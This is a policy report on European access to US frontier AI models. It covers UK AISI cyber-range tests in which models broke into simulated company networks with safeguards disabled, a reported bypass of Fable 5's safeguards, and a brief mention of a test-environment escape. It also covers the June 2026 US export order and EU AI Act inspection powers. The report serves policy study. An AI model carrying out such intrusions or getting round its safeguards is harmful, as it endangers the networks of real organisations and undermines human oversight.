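No British law requires developers to give AISI their models. Kanishka Narayan, the AI minister, told Parliament in October 2025 that the institute tests models before and after release "in voluntary collaboration with leading AI developers". He said it had tested more than 30 models since 2023 (Parallel Parliament, *Artificial Intelligence*, 2025). The Decoder reports at least 16, including three frontier models that AISI tested before their public launch.

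AISI makes arrangements separately with each company. For example, it has signed a new memorandum of understanding with Google DeepMind on research. Such a document normally records both sides' intentions without being legally binding.

The government has wavered over whether to legislate. In July 2025 another minister, Feryal Clark, promised AI legislation when asked about compulsory testing before release, in an answer that Parallel Parliament also reproduces. But in the King's Speech of May 2026 the government announced 37 bills and mentioned no plans to regulate AI further, according to Osborne Clarke's *Regulatory Outlook*. After the July incident Narayan defended the voluntary system but did not rule out a law. UC Today's *Could the UK Tighten AI Regulation?* reports that he would consider compulsory tests if the existing mechanisms failed. On 30 November the prime minister, Andy Burnham,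 was still asking companies to be transparent and to work with AISI, according to the Prime Minister's Office's *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026).

The Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research group on data and AI, wants a dedicated regulator that could compel developers to provide models for testing and set conditions for their release. It credits AISI with world-class technical skill but objects that AISI relies on companies' cooperation and has no link to regulatory action, according to MLex's *UK AI model testing leaves regulatory enforcement gap, says top research group* (2026). The Tony Blair Institute argues in *Getting the UK's legislative strategy for AI right* that AISI should not become a regulator, because that would threaten its standing as a trusted, independent technical body.

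These positions are compatible, since a separate regulator could hold the powers while AISI ran the tests. But developers might then be more guarded with AISI, knowing that anything they showed it informally could reach the regulator. *The UK's AI Security Institute* (Taylor, 2026) describes the institute as treading a delicate path while calls for regulation grow louder.

A duty to submit models for testing before they go on sale would also have missed Mythos Preview, which Anthropic never put on general sale. A British law would have to cover restricted releases to include it, and would still have little power over a company that kept a model out of Britain.

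### The April test of Mythos Preview

AISI has run the same tests of hacking skill since 2023, so it could compare Mythos Preview directly with earlier systems, an advantage noted in the law firm Stephenson Harwood's *That Mythos moment*. The simpler tests are "capture-the-flag" challenges, in which a model has to find and use a weakness in a system to retrieve hidden text. No model could complete the expert-level challenges before April 2025. Mythos Preview solved them 73% of the time, according to AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*.

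Each of these challenges tests one skill, whereas a real attack on a company takes dozens of steps across many machines. AISI therefore also tests models on simulated networks called cyber ranges. One range, The Last Ones, simulates a company network in which an attacker needs 32 steps to take full control. AISI estimates that this would take a human expert 20 hours. Mythos Preview was the first model to complete all 32 steps. It did so in three of its ten attempts and averaged 22 steps across all ten. The next best model, Claude Opus 4.6, averaged 16.

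AISI allowed up to 100 million tokens for each attempt and found that Mythos Preview was still making progress as it approached that limit. At the prices Glasswing members pay, an attempt that used all 100 million tokens would cost between $2,500 and $12,500 before discounts, depending on the mix of input and output tokens.

The Last Ones had no active defenders, lacked defensive tools that real companies often have, and did not penalise the model for actions that would set off an alarm. AISI therefore concluded only that Mythos Preview could attack "small, weakly defended and vulnerable enterprise systems" once it had access to the network, and that it was uncertain whether the model would succeed against well-defended ones. The model failed on a second range, Cooling Tower, which focuses on industrial control systems. But it got stuck in the ordinary office-computer part of that network,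 so the test gives little evidence of how it would handle a power station's equipment.

Ten attempts is also a small sample, and three successes in ten are compatible with a true success rate anywhere from about 7% to 65%. Shah (2026) reports in *Anthropic Claude Mythos cyber capabilities advance rapidly in new AISI tests* that a newer version of Mythos Preview, which AISI tested a month later, completed The Last Ones in six of ten attempts and Cooling Tower in three of ten. The improvement on The Last Ones could be luck, but the Cooling Tower result is better evidence of progress because no model had completed that range before.

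These tests gave the British government evidence to compare with Anthropic's own account, which sceptics thought was exaggerated. Some pointed out that OpenAI's GPT-5.5 equalled Mythos Preview on several cyber benchmarks, as Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) recounts. AISI's results partly support both sides. Mythos Preview was a real advance on earlier models, but GPT-5.5 soon became the second model to complete one of the institute's cyber ranges, according to Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation*.

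AISI also uses its tests to estimate how fast models are improving. In November 2025 it estimated that their cyber capabilities were doubling every eight months, and by February 2026 every 4.7 months. Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then exceeded the faster estimate by a wide margin, though it was unclear whether they marked a new trend or a single jump, according to The Decoder's *New Claude Mythos becomes the first AI model to clear all cyberattack*. A ministry replacing old software can use such an estimate to judge how much time it has, though AISI had to revise the figure within three months.

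### Zero Energy, from construction to advice

In April AISI wrote that ranges without defences would soon be so easy that they could not distinguish the best models from one another. Constantin (2026) reports in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* that AISI spent five months designing, building and securing a harder range, called Zero Energy. Faisal (2026) writes in *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra Cracks the UK's Toughest Cyber Test in Five Hours* that it simulates the network of a fictional company that does sensitive commercial research. The security firm SpecterOps helped build the range, and the National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), Britain's counterpart to the BSI, reviewed the design.

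Each of the earlier ranges contained a weak path that the designers had left for a model to find, but Zero Energy did not. The technical report, *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026), calls the network "threat-modelled", meaning that the designers had worked out how attackers would probably proceed and built the defences accordingly. To get in, a model would have to find a route that AISI itself did not know about.

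OpenAI let AISI test a version of GPT-6.2 Astra from 10 to 13 November 2026, before its release. The cyber safeguards, which are meant to stop the public product from helping with attacks, were switched off. Testing without them shows what the model could do for someone who had bypassed them or stolen a copy.

AISI ran the test 12 times, and GPT-6.2 Astra broke into the network every time without human help during the attack. Its predecessor, GPT-6 Astra, succeeded in all 11 runs it completed. An infrastructure fault unrelated to the model stopped the 12th, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI’s GPT-6.2 Astra Completes All 12 Tests* (2026). The older GPT-5.6 Sol, which AISI included as a control, failed every time.

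| Results published in 2026 | Model | Range | Successful runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 13 April | Mythos Preview | The Last Ones | 3 of 10 |
| 13 April | Mythos Preview | Cooling Tower | None |
| 13 May | Mythos Preview, newer version | The Last Ones | 6 of 10 |
| 13 May | Mythos Preview, newer version | Cooling Tower | 3 of 10 |
| 1 December | GPT-5.6 Sol | Zero Energy | None |
| 1 December | GPT-6 Astra | Zero Energy | 11 of 11 |
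| 1 December | GPT-6.2 Astra | Zero Energy | 12 of 12 |

GPT-6.2 Astra's median run took 15.4 hours and cost $168 in model usage, compared with 42.6 hours and $429 for GPT-6 Astra. The fastest run, by GPT-6.2 Astra, took 5 hours and 18 minutes and cost about $50.

The 12 runs took about 15 hours each, or some 185 hours in total. That is nearly twice the four days AISI had the model, so the institute must have run several copies of the network in parallel. The model usage for all 12 runs probably cost around $2,000, which any European agency could afford. It would be much harder to get the five months of work from people who know how to secure a network and how to break into one.

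The model's safeguards were off, so the result does not show what a customer could do with the public product. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) notes that no security team was watching the network and that a setup error gave the model a head start. If GPT-5.6 Sol had the same head start, its failures show that the error alone was not enough for a model to succeed.

Zero Energy had the strong security that the earlier ranges lacked, so the test is good evidence that these models can break into a hardened network that nobody is monitoring. It is weaker evidence that they could break into a bank with analysts on duty all night, because the analysts would have had 15 hours to notice a typical attack.

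The December results also cover only one company's models. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) gives no figures for the current models from Anthropic or Google. The institute expects to test other developers' models, but until it does, the British government cannot use Zero Energy to compare different companies' models.

AISI has no power to stop a release, and OpenAI had been selling GPT-6.2 Astra for about two weeks when AISI published these results. The government could still warn the model's potential victims, and on the same day the NCSC published *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response* (2026), telling all organisations that the risks had changed. The agency wants them to expose fewer systems to the internet and install patches within hours, according to KBY Technologies' *NCSC AI Cyber Step Change* (2026). The cost figures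 support that advice, since almost any attacker could afford $168.

OpenAI had already rated GPT-6.2 Astra "Critical" for cyber capability at launch, so an agency without its own tests could have given much the same warning. AISI's results support that rating. Independent tests would be more useful if a developer had rated a dangerous model as safe, which an agency cannot predict.

Tests like these go out of date quickly. The two newest models both got perfect scores the first time AISI used its Zero Energy range, so AISI can no longer use it to tell which of two leading models is more capable, only how quickly and cheaply each succeeds. Henry de Zoete, AISI's chief executive, wrote that "we expected this range to hold for a lot longer". A state that wants testing capacity therefore has to keep paying for new tests.

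Simulations also give only a limited understanding of how models perform in practice, as Britain's science ministry (DSIT) and the NCSC acknowledged in *When AI Leaves the Lab* (2026). The two bodies have therefore begun to explore how frontier models can help defend government systems. They published the paper on 12 June, the day the US government ordered Anthropic to cut off foreign users. Trials in live systems can show things that simulations cannot, but a department that comes to rely on the model has more to lose if access stops.

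### France, Spain and Germany

The continental bodies that people compare with AISI have different jobs. France launched INESIA, its national institute for the evaluation and security of AI, in early 2025 with a mandate close to AISI's. INESIA is a network of existing organisations, including the cybersecurity agency ANSSI and the computer science institute Inria, and the prime minister's secretariat for defence and national security helps steer it. A network can start work without hiring new staff, but its experts still work for organisations that have other priorities.

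Spain's AI supervisory agency, AESIA, checks whether organisations in Spain use AI safely and lawfully. It could ask a Spanish hospital how the hospital uses a model, but the European Commission supervises Anthropic and OpenAI as developers of general-purpose models.

The Decoder gives staff and funding figures for AISI but none for INESIA or AESIA, so its comparison doesn't show how far behind they are. It also argues more broadly that Europe lacks a counterpart to AISI able to deal with developers at the same technical level. That may be unfair to Germany's BSI, which never had the chance to show whether it could run a test like The Last Ones.

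The German government still had no access to Mythos in mid-June, according to DPA's *Minister* (2026). Interior minister Alexander Dobrindt responded to the US order by calling for Europe to develop similar capabilities itself rather than rely on partners and friends. He thought it quite possible that China would soon have them too. Building European models would take far longer than setting up a testing team, and Germany would still need such a team to find out what American and Chinese models could do to its networks.

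Late in 2026, AISI and ENISA were the only European public bodies known to have tested a Mythos model.

### What testing capacity gives a state

Britain's experience supports the claim that capable testers get better access. AISI had Mythos Preview in April, when the BSI did not. In late July, AISI was running Mythos 5, about seven weeks before the Commission confirmed ENISA's tests. The model was reportedly limited to approved US organisations, so AISI must have been an exception.

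Testing skill may not fully explain AISI's access to US models. Britain is also one of the closest intelligence allies of the United States, it started before anyone else, and its institute cannot impose fines. Any of these might make a US company, or the US government, more comfortable with AISI than with an EU authority. A tester can also get access without AISI's record, as ENISA did when OpenAI gave it GPT-6 Astra within about a week of the model's release. Skill probably helps most when a developer is hesitant, as Anthropic was in April.

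The gain in knowledge is easier to show. When AISI warned about Mythos Preview, it could report how often the model had succeeded, on what kind of network, and which conditions had made the task easier than it would be in real life. According to The Decoder, Narayan said in April that AISI had already acted on its findings.

A testing team is also still partly useful if American companies stop cooperating, because it can examine open-weight models without anyone's permission. AISI has tested two from China, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, and found that they performed about as well on cyber tasks as closed models released four to seven months earlier. If that gap holds, AISI's tests of closed models give an early indication of what attackers will be able to download about half a year later. AISI cautions that its measurement does not predict whether open-weight models will repeat the jumps made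 by Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5.

A testing institute does not guarantee a country's supply of frontier AI and can be only one part of a plan to secure it. The order of 12 June cut off British users of Fable 5 although Britain had the most experienced testers in Europe. AISI's expertise may have helped it get a model back for testing, but it did not help a hospital that had built Fable 5 into its work. Daniel Privitera, founder of the Berlin non-profit KIRA, told POLITICO in April that Europe had no plan for securing access to frontier AI.

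The tests also depend on the developer's consent. AISI had access to GPT-6.2 Astra for four days before its release, and in September it reportedly had no access to the newer Mythos 5.1. AISI's cyber reports are poor evidence of whether this dependence makes it reluctant to criticise the companies, because a developer may not mind a government saying that its model is extremely capable.

The letter about AI risks that AISI published on 30 November, at Burnham's request, is more telling. The institute wrote that current safety methods have "significant limitations" and that there is no reliable proof they will work for more powerful systems, according to The Straits Times' *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* (2026). AISI published this assessment, which developers would not want to publicise, while it still depended on them for access.

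OpenAI and Anthropic are also to support the British government's new AI Biosecurity Lab with up to £200 million in credits for the use of their models, twice what the government is putting into the lab. The lab is separate from AISI, and the credits may well speed up useful research. But the ministers who would have to decide on compulsory testing will have a large project that relies on support from two companies they would be regulating.

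### One institute or 27

If every EU member state wanted a team as large as AISI's, the 27 governments would need at least 2,700 technical specialists in total. The Commission's AI Office struggled to fill far fewer posts, partly because pay scales were rigid and hiring was so slow that candidates took other jobs. The governments would also have to compete with one another and with the developers for the same few people.

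Developers would also resist, because each additional tester increases the risk of a leak. A company that allows four days for testing before a release is unlikely to give 27 institutes access to its model in that time. Each institute would also need its own protection against the kind of escape that AISI suffered in July. Small states such as Malta and Estonia could hardly afford that protection, and a badly secured test would endanger their neighbours too.

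National governments have reasons to want their own testers. National security is their responsibility under the EU treaties, and the most valuable tests may depend on secret information. A defence ministry that wants to know whether a model could find a weakness in its radar software will not show that software to 26 other governments. Separate teams can also catch each other's mistakes. Had AISI missed the setup error in Zero Energy, a second institute's results on a different range might have exposed it. And if all 27 states relied on one shared institute, a developer could shut them all out by refusing it access.

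The refusal would also hurt the developer more, because it would be turning away a body that represented the whole EU market. Small states gain most from a shared institute, since they would probably get no access on their own. France and Germany might do better alone with some developers, but they would still have to build ranges that other European countries were also building.

These arguments favour dividing the work. A shared centre could negotiate access, build the ranges and keep the test environment secure, which are the expensive parts and the most wasteful to duplicate. Each government would need only a small cleared team to bring its secret questions, run them at the centre and take the answers home. The test platform that ENISA and the Commission's research centre are due to finish by the end of 2026 could become such a centre, but only if the EU's agreements with developers let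 national experts use the models as well as ENISA's own staff.

Governments could also use British expertise, since Burnham offered on 30 November to open AISI's capabilities to other countries. A state without testers could learn from AISI much sooner than it could train its own. It would then depend on Britain for access to the models, which Britain itself has only with the consent of the developers and, since June, of the US government.

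## The US order of 12 June 2026 that cut off foreign users

At 5:21pm Eastern time on Friday 12 June 2026, Anthropic received a letter from US Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick. He told the company that it now needed a licence to supply Mythos 5 or Fable 5 "to any destination worldwide or to any 'foreign person' wherever located", according to *Lutnick’s letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026), a Bloomberg report carried by News Times. The requirement would last until further notice. Lutnick threatened "prompt criminal and civil penalties" if the company disobeyed, according to *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026), a Reuters report carried by Dawn. Anthropic had roughly 90 minutes to comply, according to the law firm Spencer Fane's *Ceasefire, Not Peace Treaty* (2026).

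That night Anthropic disabled both models for all its customers, including Americans. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026), the order covered even the company's foreign employees. Anthropic's older models stayed available everywhere, so a European office that lost Fable 5 could go back to one of those.

Fable 5 had been on sale for only three days, so few organisations can have relied on it heavily. Some may have been using it without choosing to, because certain business software switches automatically to the newest model, as the law firm Greenberg Traurig warned its clients in *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* (2026). A similar order against a model that European hospitals and ministries had used for a year would do much more damage.

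### Why Americans lost access too

US export rules classify people by legal status as well as by location. The term "foreign person" covers anyone who is neither a US citizen nor a lawful permanent resident, and any organisation incorporated outside the United States. A German researcher in San Francisco on a temporary visa therefore lost the right to use Fable 5, while a German colleague with permanent residency did not. Lutnick's wording also covered every destination abroad, so it seems to have barred an American citizen working in Berlin.

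Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) says the company shut off access for everyone because it had "no reliable way to verify nationality in real-time". A website can estimate a user's location from an internet address, but not determine their nationality. Corporate customers made the problem harder. As Greenberg Traurig pointed out, requests also reach a model through sales platforms, coding tools and automated agents, so Anthropic would have needed to know the nationality of people using other companies' products. The company had 90 minutes to act and faced a threat of prosecution, and cutting off all users was the only sure way to exclude foreigners.

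### The staged return

Anthropic's technical staff met US officials almost daily after the order. More than 80 cybersecurity executives and experts, including some from Nvidia and Adobe, asked the government to lift it. On 26 June Lutnick allowed Anthropic to supply Mythos 5 to a list of organisations, their foreign employees and Anthropic's own foreign staff. He kept the restrictions on Fable 5 and reserved the right to change the list "at any time", according to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026).

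In a statement quoted by DW, Anthropic described the approved users as US organisations that "operate and defend critical infrastructure". The French government could not use Mythos 5, although a French engineer employed by one of these organisations now could.

On 30 June Lutnick withdrew the licence requirement for both models. Anthropic put Fable 5 back on sale worldwide the next day.

| Date in 2026 | Who could use Fable 5 | Who could use Mythos 5 |
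|---|---|---|
| 9 June | The general public | A small number of Glasswing partners |
| 12 June | No customers | No customers |
| 26 June | No customers | US organisations on the Commerce Department's list |
| 1 July | The general public | A set of US organisations; international Glasswing partners still waiting |

Lutnick wrote in a letter of 30 June that a licence was "no longer required" for either model, according to Cyber Security News' *U.S. Lifts Export Controls on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (2026). Yet Anthropic did not return Mythos 5 to its foreign partners, writing that it was still coordinating with the US government to widen access. AISI had the model by late July, but ENISA did not get it until September.

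The US government therefore kept some influence over Mythos 5 after the legal restriction had ended. Lutnick wrote in the 26 June letter that Anthropic had promised to work with the government on "protocols and standards and releases" for the two models, but he gave no details. The terms that ENISA was still negotiating with Anthropic were a separate obstacle.

### How export law reached a model on a US server

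The Commerce Department's order depended on treating a foreign user's conversation with a hosted model as an export. Export controls began with goods that cross a border, but a hosted model's parameters stay in the data centre.

The department's powers come from the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 and the regulations under it, which its Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) administers. BIS usually publishes a list of controlled items, and exporters check their products against it. But it can also send a single company an "is informed" letter, requiring it to get a licence for a particular kind of transaction. The letter is private and takes effect immediately, without public consultation. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* (2026) notes that BIS has used such letters fairly regularly to stop sales of chips and chip-making equipment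 to particular Chinese customers.

The law firm Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) describes the two legal grounds Lutnick cited. One is a regulation against exports that could reach military intelligence services in certain countries, including China and Russia. The other is a section of the 2018 act that permits interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. An export control expert told Reuters that the department had never used this power before.

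The first ground is a poor fit for the order because it concerns a limited set of hostile countries, while Lutnick applied the licence requirement to the whole world. The government could argue that a Chinese agent might use a login from Belgium, but Mayer Brown calls a worldwide requirement on these grounds "without precedent".

The harder legal problem is what Anthropic was supposed to be exporting. Rozenshtein (2026), in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, distinguishes three possibilities, which would have very different effects in Europe:

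- **The parameters.** These are the clearest case of controlled technology. But a customer never receives them, so a control on them would mainly affect Anthropic's foreign employees.
- **Particular answers.** The regulations cover information necessary to develop or use certain controlled items, which might include instructions for a cyberattack. On this theory Anthropic would have to block some answers, and a European hospital could keep using the model for everything else.
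- **Any use of the model.** Only this theory justifies shutting out every foreign user, and it has the weakest support in existing law.

BIS had long taken a narrower view. In advisory opinions of 2009, 2011 and 2014, it treated remote use of cloud software as outside export controls as long as the customer did not receive the underlying technology or source code. In January 2026 the House of Representatives passed the Remote Access Security Act, a bill to bring remote access under export control, which suggests that BIS did not already have that power.

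The government's best counterargument may rest on distillation, which means training a new model on the answers of an existing one. A user who asks enough questions can reproduce some of a model's capabilities without access to its parameters. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* finds this argument weak. Engineers can also work backwards from a finished program to its source code, yet the regulations don't treat showing the finished program to a foreigner in the United States as an export. The comparison is useful but incomplete, because it covers only foreigners on US soil. For a user in Berlin, the question is whether Anthropic sent the model abroad.

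Hosting a US model in Europe could strengthen the American legal case. If Amazon ran a copy of Fable 5 in a German data centre, the model's parameters would have crossed the border, and the US could call that an export without a new legal theory.

Legion LegalTech, an Anthropic customer with employees in Canada, sued on 23 June to have the order struck down, arguing among other things that the department had exceeded its authority. Lutnick withdrew the order a week later. For European users, the speed of these events matters more than the strength of the legal arguments. Anthropic obeyed within hours even though it thought the order was wrong, and even a successful lawsuit would probably have taken longer than the 18 days the controls lasted.

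### What foreign governments could learn or contest

Lutnick's letter went to Anthropic, and the procedure gave other governments no role in the decision. Anthropic had to apply for any licences, so a European ministry that wanted an exemption would have had to persuade the company to request one or lobby Washington directly. There is no sign that allies received formal notice. They could read Anthropic's statement that evening and the letter after Bloomberg published it on 16 June.

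Lutnick's letter warned in general terms that military intelligence services in hostile countries might use the models, but it gave no evidence for this. Anthropic complained that it had received no specific details of the concern in writing and only verbal evidence of a problem with Fable 5.

Even members of Congress did not know how the department had reached its decision. On 18 June, two Democrats and two Republicans sent Lutnick a letter with 12 questions (Office of Rep. Liccardo, 2026). They asked what standard he had applied, whether other companies' models had the same capability, what Anthropic would have to do to restore access, and who in the administration would decide. Foreign governments needed the same answers but had less standing to demand them.

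The US State Department, which manages relations with allies, did not have to approve the order either. It normally reviews export licence applications, along with the defence and energy departments. But Jeffrey Kessler, the head of BIS, told a House committee in July that an "is informed" letter does not require their sign-off, and that this one had not gone through interagency review, according to S&P Global (2026). An official whose job is to stop dangerous exports could therefore cut off every allied government without consulting the State Department.

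### The disputed trigger

The order followed a report by Amazon researchers that they had found a way around some of Fable 5's safeguards. The administration and Anthropic disagree about how serious this was. David Sacks, formerly the White House's chief adviser on AI, said the administration had asked Anthropic to fix the weakness or withdraw the model, and the company had refused. Anthropic said the researchers had obtained only routine defensive work that weaker models, including China's Kimi K2.7, could also do.

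Anthropic objected to the order's process as well as its factual basis. It accepts that a government should be able to block an unsafe release, but wants the law to set out a procedure that is "transparent, fair, clear, and grounded in technical facts". The order came in a private letter with a 90-minute deadline, which met none of these conditions.

Kessler told Congress that the order was based on the government's own assessment of the risk, and pointed to the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the Commerce Department's testing body. But according to Anthropic, CAISI tested the safeguards from before and after the dispute and agreed that both were extraordinarily strong. If that is accurate, CAISI's findings give little support to the department's decision. However, Anthropic has a stake in the matter, and it trained a new filter against the reported method before the government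 let Fable 5 return.

European governments could not settle this dispute for themselves, though Britain was a partial exception. AISI had helped test Fable 5's safeguards before the launch, so Britain had some independent knowledge of the product, but it lost access at the same time as everyone else.

### Early access for the US government

Ten days before the letter, President Trump had signed an executive order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (White House, 2026), that directs federal agencies to design a voluntary framework for the most capable models. The National Security Agency decides which models have strong enough cyber capabilities to qualify. Developers may then give the government access to a qualifying model for up to 30 days before they release it to other trusted partners, and may work with the government to choose those partners.

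The order therefore invites developers to provide early access but does not require it. The French AI and Digital Council's June note overstates this a little when it says the order calls on companies to hand over their models 30 days before public release. The order sets 30 days as the maximum, and the period ends when the first outside partners receive the model, which may be well before the public does. Under section 3(c), nothing in that part of the order authorises a mandatory licence for releasing new models.

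Lutnick imposed a licence requirement anyway. He did not breach the executive order, because section 3(c) limits only what that order authorises, and a later clause leaves government departments' existing powers intact. But developers had now seen what could happen outside the voluntary route. In July, when a congressman asked how the government could make the next company come forward, Kessler said companies now knew that BIS had "tools at our disposal to limit the dissemination of the models".

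There are signs that the pressure worked. On 26 June another developer, evidently OpenAI, announced that at the government's request it was giving its new models first to a small group of partners, and that it had told the government who they were. It called this a short-term step. Anthropic promised US agencies expanded early access to its models and safeguards, staff to work alongside their testers, computing power for their research, and advance copies of its reports on hackers.

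European governments have no comparable position. The executive order directs US agencies to help rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities get access to these models where appropriate, and does not mention allies. If an American company and the American government jointly choose which partners receive a model first, a European bank is competing for a place with American organisations that the order names as priorities.

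### Anthropic's quarrel with the Pentagon

Earlier in the year Anthropic had refused to let the US military use its models for domestic surveillance or fully autonomous weapons. In February the Pentagon designated it a "supply chain risk", a national-security blacklisting that Anthropic was still challenging in court when it received the June letter.

This history led some observers to suspect that the export order was a further punishment. Defence Secretary Pete Hegseth encouraged the suspicion by celebrating the order and writing that it vindicated his decision to expel Anthropic from the Pentagon. Rozenshtein notes that the government also reportedly had no plans to restrict other companies' models with similar cyber capabilities.

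Other evidence suggests that the order was not revenge. The complaint began with Amazon, a major investor in Anthropic that had nothing obvious to gain from the shutdown. A person close to Anthropic told Reuters that the government had tested Fable 5 and approved it before its release. Officials looking for an excuse to ban the model would probably not have done so. Lutnick also lifted the controls after 18 days, while the Pentagon's separate dispute continued. There is no proof that bad relations caused the order, though they may have made officials less patient with Anthropic's explanations.

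The possibility is troubling for European customers whichever account is right, because foreign buyers cannot assess or influence the risk from a developer's quarrel with its own government over American military policy. European officials who admired Anthropic's refusal to supply autonomous weapons would also have to accept that such a refusal might make the company a less reliable supplier.

### Which limits stand in December 2026

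The June licence requirement is no longer in force. Before Lutnick imposed it, the main US control on AI models had been a Biden administration rule from January 2025 that required licences to export the parameters of the most advanced models. The Trump administration announced in May 2025 that it would not enforce that rule.

In November 2026 BIS formally removed most of it, including the control on parameters, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). The new rule took effect on 19 November and covers advanced chips and the data centres that house them. It does not limit foreign use of AI models, although BIS announced it as a measure on "remote access". An exporter now needs a licence if it knows that the chips will go into a data centre that provides large amounts of computing power to companies based in China, Macau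 or other countries under a US arms embargo. The rule could therefore affect a European data centre that rents capacity to a large Chinese customer, but it does not affect a European ministry that uses Fable 5.

The power that the Commerce Department claimed in June remains, and Kessler defended it in July, after the controls had ended. "Is informed" letters are private, so a foreign government cannot tell from the published rules whether BIS has sent one to another developer. It might find out only when a service stops.

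### The reaction in Europe

The first political reactions were more about future models than the practical effects of losing Fable 5, which had barely begun. In Germany, for example, Dobrindt called for home-grown capabilities, and in Britain Narayan said that frontier models would decide wars.

The French AI and Digital Council produced the most detailed response. It interpreted the order as part of the US contest with China, extending to models the controls that Washington had already placed on chips. It also thought the US government wanted to stop Chinese laboratories from distilling American models. The letter supports the connection to China, since Lutnick cited Chinese and Russian military intelligence. Preventing distillation is a plausible further motive, but the published accounts of the letter do not mention it.

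The Council also feared that AI was turning from a cheap commodity into a scarce resource that a few companies and governments would ration. Events since June support this for specialised hacking models, which developers still release selectively, but not for general-purpose models, which Anthropic, OpenAI and Google have continued to sell in Europe.

It proposed that public bodies give preference to European suppliers and that large industrial companies buy more from them. It also proposed that France and the EU reserve part of the computing power they help to pay for, so that European developers can use it to build frontier models. The Council worried that new data centres in France might otherwise serve mainly American companies. It also saw a chance to recruit foreign researchers unsettled by US restrictions, although Lutnick let Anthropic's foreign staff use Mythos 5 again after two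 weeks.

Most of this would take years and would not have helped anyone on 13 June, but two of the Council's less ambitious suggestions would have. It wanted every organisation to keep an up-to-date assessment of its digital dependencies, and it wanted rules on portability and interoperability, which make it easier to switch suppliers. An office that knows which of its systems use Fable 5, and has already tested a replacement, can get through an 18-day interruption with little trouble. If the replacement is another American model, though, the office is still exposed to an order that covers all the US companies.

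### Whether the order proved the kill switch real

The Council called the suspension the "materialisation" of the kill switch, meaning that a threat Europeans had discussed in theory had happened. (The AI Kill Switch Act, a bill that two members of Congress introduced in July, uses the term differently, for a means of stopping an AI system that has gone rogue.) Reiners (2026), by contrast, argues that the fears were overblown in *Washington Could Defuse Europe’s “Kill Switch” Fears*, an article for the Washington think tank CEPA. He says the administration reacted hastily to a reported weakness in one product and used the only tool it had. He adds that if it wanted to coerce its allies, it could do so without requiring its most profitable companies to shut off their own services.

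Reiners is probably right about the government's motives. An order designed to put pressure on Europe would not have cut off American customers or the foreign engineers whom Anthropic needed to repair the safeguards. Lutnick's reported conditions concerned Anthropic's safeguards and its cooperation with the US government, and there is no report that he asked European governments for anything. He also gave way quickly. A long ban would have damaged confidence in the whole American AI industry, and Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public.

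But the Council also thought that the main target was China, and it did not claim that Washington had set out to coerce Europe. It warned about what the US government is able to do, which Reiners' argument about motive does not address. The 12 June order was the first known case of the US government withdrawing a frontier model from every allied country. It showed that the government can do so on a Friday evening with one letter, and that a company will comply even if it disagrees.

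A hasty decision may be harder to prepare for than a deliberate threat. A government that threatens its allies has to tell them what it wants, so they can negotiate. In June, European governments had nothing to offer because the dispute was about a technical report they had not seen. Reiners' remark that export controls were the only available tool is less reassuring than he intends, since officials are likely to use them again in the next emergency.

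His argument about cost is stronger, but it applies mainly to a total shutdown. Under the cheaper method in the letter of 26 June, the government approves named organisations and can remove any of them later. Removing one European agency would cost Anthropic very little revenue. An order to block a single country would also be easier to carry out than the 12 June order, because a company can check a customer's location more easily than the nationality of every user. The government could also use sanctions. According to Harvard Law Review, US sanctions on Russia already cover some cloud services, but sanctions law probably could not have supported an order as broad as the 12 June one.

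Reiners himself does not think that Washington would never use this power. He writes that it wants loyalty from its allies "while reserving the right to leverage its dominance when convenient", and he urges it to guarantee their access. European officials had asked for such guarantees in the summer and received none. (He also says that controls on frontier models have only tightened since the G7 summit in mid-June, which overlooks their removal two weeks later.)

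The order is also limited evidence of Washington's ability to cut off foreign users. It affected two models from one company and left that company's other products running. No court approved the legal theory behind it. It had no effect on open-weight models that Europeans had already downloaded, and it gives little indication of whether Washington could keep a ban in place for months if the US technology industry opposed it. A European government can reasonably think another such order unlikely in any given month and still refuse to let a hospital or a cyber defence unit depend on a single US model with no tested replacement.

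## The EU AI Act as a legal right to inspect foreign models

ENISA could test Mythos 5 in September 2026 because Anthropic agreed. Since 2 August 2026 the EU AI Act has allowed the European Commission to demand access to a general-purpose model without the developer's agreement, and to fine a developer that refuses. Stan (2026) notes in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* that these powers cover any company that offers such a model in the EU, wherever it is headquartered. By early December the Commission had sent OpenAI and Anthropic requests for information, but it is not known to have used the Act to test a model.

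### What the Commission can demand

Four articles of the Act matter here. Under *Article 91*, the Commission may request the documents the Act requires a developer to keep, such as the technical description of a model, and any other information it needs to check compliance. The Commission sets the deadline. The developer is responsible for incomplete or misleading answers, even if its lawyers supplied them.

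Under *Article 92*, the AI Office may test the model itself after consulting the AI Board, which is made up of member states' representatives. It may do so if the documents were not enough to judge whether the developer is complying, or to investigate a systemic risk, meaning a danger of large-scale harm in the EU. The Commission may appoint independent experts to run the tests, and may request access through the developer's ordinary interface or by other technical means, including access to the source code.

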